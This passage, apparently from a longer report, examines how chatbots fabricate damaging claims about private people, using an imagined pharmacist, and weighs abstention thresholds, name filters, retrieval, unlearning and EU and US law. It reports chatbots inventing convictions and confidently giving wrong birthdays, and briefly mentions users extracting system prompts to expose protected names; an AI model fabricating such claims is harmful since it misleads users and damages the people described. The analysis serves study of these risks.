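The confidence a model needs before answering can also be calculated from the harm a mistake would do. If a correct answer does 1 unit of good and a mistake does L units of harm, the model should answer only when p, its probability of being correct, is greater than L/(1 + L). Somebody who thinks that reporting a false conviction does 999 times as much harm as reporting a true one does good should demand 99.9 per cent confidence. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users.

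Users who ask about Maren also have interests that conflict with hers, because a correct guess helps them while a wrong one mostly harms her. A developer who sets the target to please users will choose a lower one than she would.

Even a modest target would prevent most fabricated accusations if the model's confidence were accurate. Very few pharmacists have been convicted of forging prescriptions, so a model that knows nothing about Maren should assign such a conviction a probability far below one half. The scheme would discourage wrong dates of birth for the same reason.

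However, penalised scoring only creates an incentive, so it does not guarantee anything. A model could learn to abstain on test questions but still be overconfident about unfamiliar people. If its confidence is accurate and it answers only when that confidence exceeds t, at most a fraction 1 − t of its answers will be wrong, but this is again an average over all questions. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking whether models follow the target by comparing their error rates at different values of t. That would show how a model behaves on the test, but Maren would still need evidence from questions about people like her.

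### Truth and damage

Every guarantee that limits false claims needs a way to recognise them. Mohri and Hashimoto state that their method works with any definition of correctness, as long as someone or something can judge each claim correct or incorrect. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a program does this by comparing each claim with a reference answer. For a well-known person, the reference can be a Wikipedia article, but nobody has written one about Maren.

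One solution is to check whether a source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google and counted the ones they could not verify as errors. Under this rule, Maren would not have to prove that she has no conviction, because an accusation with no source would count as an error. The filter would also delete some true facts that nobody has published, which is a minor drawback. But a rumour on a gossip page or a court report about another Maren Oskeld could count as support.

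Better sources create a different problem, because the filter can then reveal private facts. If a developer connects it to a criminal register so that it deletes only false accusations, every accusation that gets through is true, and a stranger can find out whether Maren has a criminal record by asking the chatbot. If the chatbot claims she has a conviction in at most one of 1,000 answers when she has none, the Pufferfish inequality at ε = 1 allows the claim in at most 2.7 of 1,000 answers when she has one. A system that meets both limits will almost never mention a conviction, whether or not it is real.

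Declining to discuss a private person is sensible, and a system can do it without a source of truth. Doing the same for a candidate for public office would hide information that voters need. A developer would have to decide who counts as a private person, and the system would have to recognise them from a name that they may share with a politician.

The developer would also have to decide which claims are damaging. Convictions and illnesses are obvious examples, but a list of topics cannot cover everything. The false statement that Maren has left the pharmacy would do her no harm in a conversation about where to buy cough medicine, but it could prevent her from buying a house if it appeared in an answer to a bank considering her for a mortgage.

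## Filters, retrieval, correction requests and the legal duty of accuracy

Developers can reduce false claims about people without any formal guarantee. They can block a person's name, train a model to decline questions about private people, let it look up information, or alter what it has learned. Someone who finds a false claim can also ask a regulator or a court to make the developer act.

*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) opens with the case of a website that quoted Reuben Binns, "professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge", on whether robots could replace a film actor. Binns is a professor at Oxford and could not recall ever speaking to the site. Binns and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model made up the quotation, and ask what could stop it from doing so again.

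An engineer can fix a wrong database entry by finding every query that returns it. A language model takes any text as input and its output is partly random, so nobody can check every possible input and output.

### Blocking a name

In 2023 Alexander Hanff discovered that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, and asked OpenAI to erase the data from its model. According to Binns and Edwards, OpenAI responded with what Hanff took to be a filter that stopped ChatGPT from answering questions containing his name. In 2024 users found that ChatGPT would not write certain people's names.

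The simplest filter is a separate program that compares each question and answer with a list of names and stops the conversation when it finds a match. It works regardless of the model's confidence or training. If it checks every answer, it eliminates fabrications about "Maren Oskeld", the imaginary pharmacist, but only those that use her full name.

Answers outside that class get through. A user can ask about "the pharmacist in our town" or misspell the name, and the model can write "she was convicted in 2019" without naming anyone. Binns and Edwards expect that more sophisticated filters will also block too little in some cases and too much in others. An exact-match filter blocks the chatbot's answers about everyone called Maren Oskeld, including a novelist whose books it might have recommended. If a namesake really did forge prescriptions, she could request the same filter to hide a true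 story. Maren also has to learn of the false claim before she can ask for a filter.

Binns and Edwards suggest a more general filter that uses a model to check whether a prompt is likely to draw out personal data. The filter could warn the user, ask them to reword the prompt, or rewrite it. This would protect people who never complained, but it replaces an exact comparison with another model's judgement, which can be wrong.

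### Declining to answer

A developer can also use the *system prompt*, the text that a chatbot receives before the user's question, to forbid defamatory statements or to list people whom the model must not discuss. Binns and Edwards doubt that such instructions are foolproof. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that users can extract a chatbot's internal instructions with carefully designed prompts, so a list of names could reveal who had asked for protection.

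Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about private people more generally. Results may vary between models. In Wang and Song's test of familiar names, which did not include questions about private people, two models never guessed a missing occupation and the third sometimes did. Broad refusal also makes a chatbot less useful, because people have good reasons to ask about politicians, authors and company directors.

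Developers can instead try to keep personal data out of training. Binns and Edwards quote OpenAI as saying that it filters out sites that aggregate personal information. This protects privacy but may encourage fabrication. CPO Magazine describes a complaint from noyb, the privacy group that later represented Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT gave several wrong birthdays for noyb's founder, Max Schrems, and did not indicate that it had no good source. The magazine suggests that filtering out personal information may be part of the reason. If so, the filter removed the correct date without training the model to say "I don't know". Differential privacy (DP) can turn a rare fact into a wrong guess in the same way.

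### Looking things up

In retrieval, a program turns the question into a search, adds the documents it finds to the prompt, and has the model summarise them. A chatbot that retrieves one accurate newspaper profile of Maren can get her story right immediately, whereas under DP training with a strict budget she could need dozens of accurate documents to make a common false claim rare.

Retrieval also gives a single rumour more influence. If a rumour appears in only one training record, DP training keeps the model about as likely to repeat it as it would be without that record. But a chatbot that finds the same rumour in a web search can repeat it to every user who asks.

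Binns and Edwards warn that retrieval is only as good as the documents in its database. Even with good documents, the model may summarise them badly or add material from its original training. They cite 2024 tests that found fairly high hallucination rates in legal research tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, even though these search professional legal databases. Newer models may do better, but James Keene alleges that Google's search summaries were still misdescribing him in September 2026.

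The main difficulty for Maren is that a search may find nothing about her, or only pages about a namesake. Suppose that, without search, 30 per cent of a model's answers to a leading question about her contain a false accusation. If half of searches find nothing useful and the model's error rate in those cases stays the same, her risk is still 15 per cent, even if every other answer is correct. If searches about a politician fail one time in 100, the same calculation gives 0.3 per cent. Retrieval therefore helps well-documented people most, unless the developer also trains the model to abstain when a search finds nothing useful.

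### Removing or rewriting what a model learned

A developer can delete documents about somebody and retrain the model, but this is expensive. In *machine unlearning*, engineers instead try to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on those documents. In one variant, they train the model in segments and save the parameters along the way, so that they can later roll back only the segment that used a particular document.

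Unlearning is meant to produce the same model that DP uses for comparison, one trained without the person's records. Perfect unlearning of everything about Maren would therefore leave a false claim about her at its baseline probability, for example 30 per cent, because her documents never contained the accusation.

Unlearning could even make some errors more common. If engineers removed every page about Reuben Binns, they would also remove the information linking the professor to Oxford, and a model that still produced quotations attributed to Binns might place Binns at Cambridge more often.

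Unlearning also makes a model's other answers worse, and the loss grows with the amount of data to remove. Binns and Edwards point out that Google processed about three million requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten" in its first five years. They think unlearning would suit people, such as Binns himself, about whom a model has learned something but who don't appear in too many documents. That is sensible for leaks and repeated falsehoods, but the theorems on hallucination suggest that fabrication is most common for people who appear in even fewer documents, about whom a model has little or nothing to unlearn.

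*Knowledge editing* changes a fact instead of removing it. Researchers found the parts of a GPT model that produce the answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and adjusted the parameters so that the model gave a different answer. The change also carried over to questions that described the tower without naming it. They later reported inserting tens of thousands of facts, although each edit can affect the rest of the model.

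Editing could work well for a date of birth, because inserting the correct date can displace all the wrong ones. An invented conviction is harder to edit out, because no stored sentence about it exists and engineers cannot predict whether the model will next generate a dismissal or an illness. They could insert the statement that Maren has no criminal record, but this might strengthen the association between her name and crime, as seems to have happened with the law professor Mark Lemley.

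Binns and Edwards judged in December 2024 that research on unlearning and editing was still at an early stage. They found that model providers offered neither as a remedy, and at most offered filters.

### The duty of accuracy in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to *personal data*, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires organisations to keep such data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify errors without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to rectification, and Article 17 a right to erasure. In *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) trace the accuracy principle to national laws of the 1970s and say it has changed little since.

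Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. In *Nowak*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's wrong answers can be accurate data, since their purpose is to show what the candidate knew. The purpose also affects how accurate the law requires data to be. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest weighing the possible effects of an error on the person against the cost to the organisation of preventing it.

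This lets chatbot developers argue that if a chatbot's purpose is to write plausible text, a false sentence might serve that purpose perfectly well. In May 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, published a report in which a taskforce of those regulators considered the issue. According to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, the taskforce accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train ChatGPT, and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But Hummel (2024) reports in *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* that the taskforce also found that users were likely to take statements about individuals as fact "regardless of their actual accuracy".

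The taskforce therefore did not accept disclaimers as a complete answer. According to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, developers must tell users that a text may be biased or made up. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the taskforce's view that such measures help but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". In Georgia, by contrast, OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, the taskforce's report rules out technical impossibility as an excuse.

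The report is not a ruling against OpenAI. William Fry notes that the board called its views preliminary, and Hummel notes that several national investigations were still running. The regulators described the findings as their common denominator.

Some national regulators have given developers more specific advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) reports that Sweden's regulator recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review as ways to meet the accuracy principle. Li and colleagues warn of an "accuracy paradox", in which people trust a more accurate system too much and stop checking it.

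The employer in the earlier example should be about 49 per cent sure of Maren's guilt after an accusation from a chatbot that invents a conviction for one innocent person in 1,000. If a better chatbot did so for only one in 10,000, the employer should be about 90 per cent sure. The number of false accusations would fall by a factor of ten, but if the harm from each is proportional to the employer's belief, total harm would fall only by a factor of about five.

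### Is a fabricated claim personal data?

The accuracy principle protects Maren only if a claim about her counts as personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models do not store personal data, using the example sentence "Mia Müller has lied". On this view, the model holds only fragments such as "M", "ia" and "Mü", and training turns text into abstract numbers that no longer refer to anyone. The commissioner treated the tendency of "Mü" and "ller" to appear together as a fact about language, not about a woman called Mia Müller.

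Binns and Edwards reject each step. Many tokens are whole names, and the model represents a name differently depending on the surrounding words, which often single out one person. Encrypted files are also unreadable numbers, but they remain personal data for anyone with the key. A pattern of words can also carry information about a person, as when "2008 US Presidential Election winner" often comes before "Obama".

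Binns and Edwards nevertheless concede the case closest to Maren's. If no Mia Müller appears in the training data, the model may complete the sentence with "has lied" only because other people named Mia or Müller have lied. Binns and Edwards agree that the sentence might then refer to nobody and not be personal data, even if real Mia Müllers exist. On their account, the Hamburg view may be right about people with no online presence, and when neither the prompt nor the earlier part of the answer narrows the name down to one person.

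If Maren has no online presence, this concession could leave her unprotected even when a question is clearly about her. A neighbour who asks about "Maren Oskeld, the pharmacist in our town" has one woman in mind, and the answer will affect what the neighbour thinks of her. If she has some online presence, the same fabricated sentence could be personal data when given to the neighbour but not when given to someone who wants a list of typical Norwegian names.

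Jansen and Meyerdierks propose that the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. They note that the story about Holmen identified him through his full name and details that resembled his life. For a chatbot, a claim's appearance is a better test than its origin. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius define an opinion as a judgement built on known facts, and a fiction as a statement made without any. A fabricated conviction is a fiction under that definition, even though it reads like a court report.

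Because of this dispute, DP training could weaken Maren's legal case. The less a model has learned from her records, the more easily its developer can argue that the model holds nothing about her to correct. She would then have to argue that a statement about her is personal data when the chatbot writes it.

### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further against OpenAI than any other regulator, but its case did not settle whether fabrication breaks the law. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and Binns and Edwards list inaccurate personal data among its reasons. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

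The judgment of the Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) lists the violations in that decision as failing to report a data breach, training models without first identifying a legal basis, giving users too little information, not checking users' ages, and not carrying out an earlier information campaign. Inaccuracy was not among them, so even if the fine had been upheld, it would not have shown that made-up statements violate the GDPR.

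The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU office in one member state normally answers to that state's regulator for processing that affects several countries. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish office on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened its case but before it issued the fine.

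The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and it had already sent its files on continuing breaches to Ireland. Judge Damiana Colla disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. The judge held that jurisdiction can change until a regulator takes its final decision, so the Garante should have passed the whole case to Ireland. OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the court upheld the one on jurisdiction without deciding the others. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) also stresses that the court did not examine the alleged breaches.

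The ruling makes Ireland's role more important, and its regulator also has Holmen's complaint. His case is directly about a false accusation, so it is a better test than the Italian case of how the accuracy principle applies.

### Defamation or data protection

American lawyers often don't treat fabrication as a privacy violation. Cooper and colleagues report that at a 2023 workshop on generative AI and law, some computing experts on privacy asked whether convincing fakes about a person could violate intimate privacy. Defamation lawyers replied that US law would probably not recognise this as a privacy harm. They thought a victim could still sue for defamation or for *false light*, which covers publicity that gives a misleading and offensive picture of somebody.

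Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that existing defamation law is enough. A defamer need not have written the words. In a 1983 Georgia case, a phone company could be liable for mistakenly printing a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" in its phone book. On Dickinson's account, an AI developer is liable if it did not use a better design that was available, or if it learned of a false claim and kept publishing it despite a chance to correct it. DP training would not be a better design for fabricated claims, since it does not limit them, but a filter that the developer could have added after a complaint might be.

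Unlike differential privacy, European law can treat a false record as a violation of privacy even if it reveals no secret. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite *Romet v. The Netherlands*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that a failure to correct inaccurate identity information had interfered with a man's private life.

| | US defamation law | EU data protection law |
|---|---|---|
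| Who acts | The person sues in court | A regulator can investigate a complaint |
| What matters | Falsehood, damage to reputation and the company's fault | Whether personal data is accurate for its purpose |
| Main remedy | Damages | Erasure or correction, sometimes a fine |
| Main obstacle for Maren | Proving negligence and harm | Showing that the claim is personal data |

Binns and Edwards think data protection law suits ordinary people better than libel law, because a regulator can bear the cost and the victim usually wants the falsehood to stop being repeated. Damages for one false answer do not prevent the next user from receiving it. Binns and Edwards also describe libel law as inconsistent between countries and uncertain for AI. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT named him as a culprit, but apparently dropped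 the matter in February 2024.

The American classification of fabrication as defamation has one practical advantage, because people are unlikely to mistake a privacy guarantee for protection against defamation, as they easily could if fabrication were called a privacy harm.

### Can a filter count as correction?

Hanff thought a filter did not satisfy a request for erasure, and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 along with the training data containing Hanff's details. OpenAI does not seem to have done so. The GDPR's wording supports Hanff to some extent, because it requires inaccurate data to be "erased or rectified" and a filter leaves the model unchanged. If the model learned a false rumour from a web page, it can still repeat that rumour when a user gets around the filter.

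A fabricated claim is different because it does not exist until the system writes it. A filter that reliably stops the claim leaves no inaccurate data to erase, while unlearning might not stop it at all. Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* says that regulators want technical measures to prevent or correct inaccurate outputs, which suggests that prevention can be part of meeting the duty of accuracy. A good filter would probably help Maren more than a change to the model that had no measurable effect on what users read.

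A filter can stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth, but it cannot rectify the error by supplying the right one, which the person may want. GRIP quotes the taskforce's observation that OpenAI steers users from rectification towards erasure when correction is technically too difficult. A public figure who accepted erasure would disappear from the chatbot's answers, which may be worse than the original error, though a private person may want that.

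Binns and Edwards propose judging each request by the seriousness of the false claim and the burden of a remedy. Under that approach, an invented murder conviction could justify blocking a name even if this also blocks answers about other people who share it, while a wrong job title might justify only an edit. Either way, the developer should have to show that the false claim no longer appears, including when users leave out the name or add details of their own.

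### What a privacy budget can show a regulator

A developer who trains under DP can give a regulator its ε and δ, the unit of privacy and the results of memorisation tests. These are relevant to another part of Article 5, the principle of integrity and confidentiality, because they indicate how likely the model is to reveal what a particular record contains. Cooper and colleagues caution that even here formal definitions such as DP don't cover everything that privacy law protects.

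Differential privacy guarantees are not evidence of accuracy, because a chatbot that declines to discuss Maren and one that invents a conviction for her can have the same privacy budget. A good accuracy score also doesn't show that a model protects private information, since a chatbot that correctly reveals Maren's epilepsy to a stranger has made no factual error.

A strict privacy budget may also make a request for rectification harder to satisfy. If the developer responds by adding one accurate document about Maren to the next training run, DP limits how much that document can make the false claim less likely. The developer would have to make the correction outside DP training, through retrieval, an edit or a filter, and then test the chatbot's answers about her.
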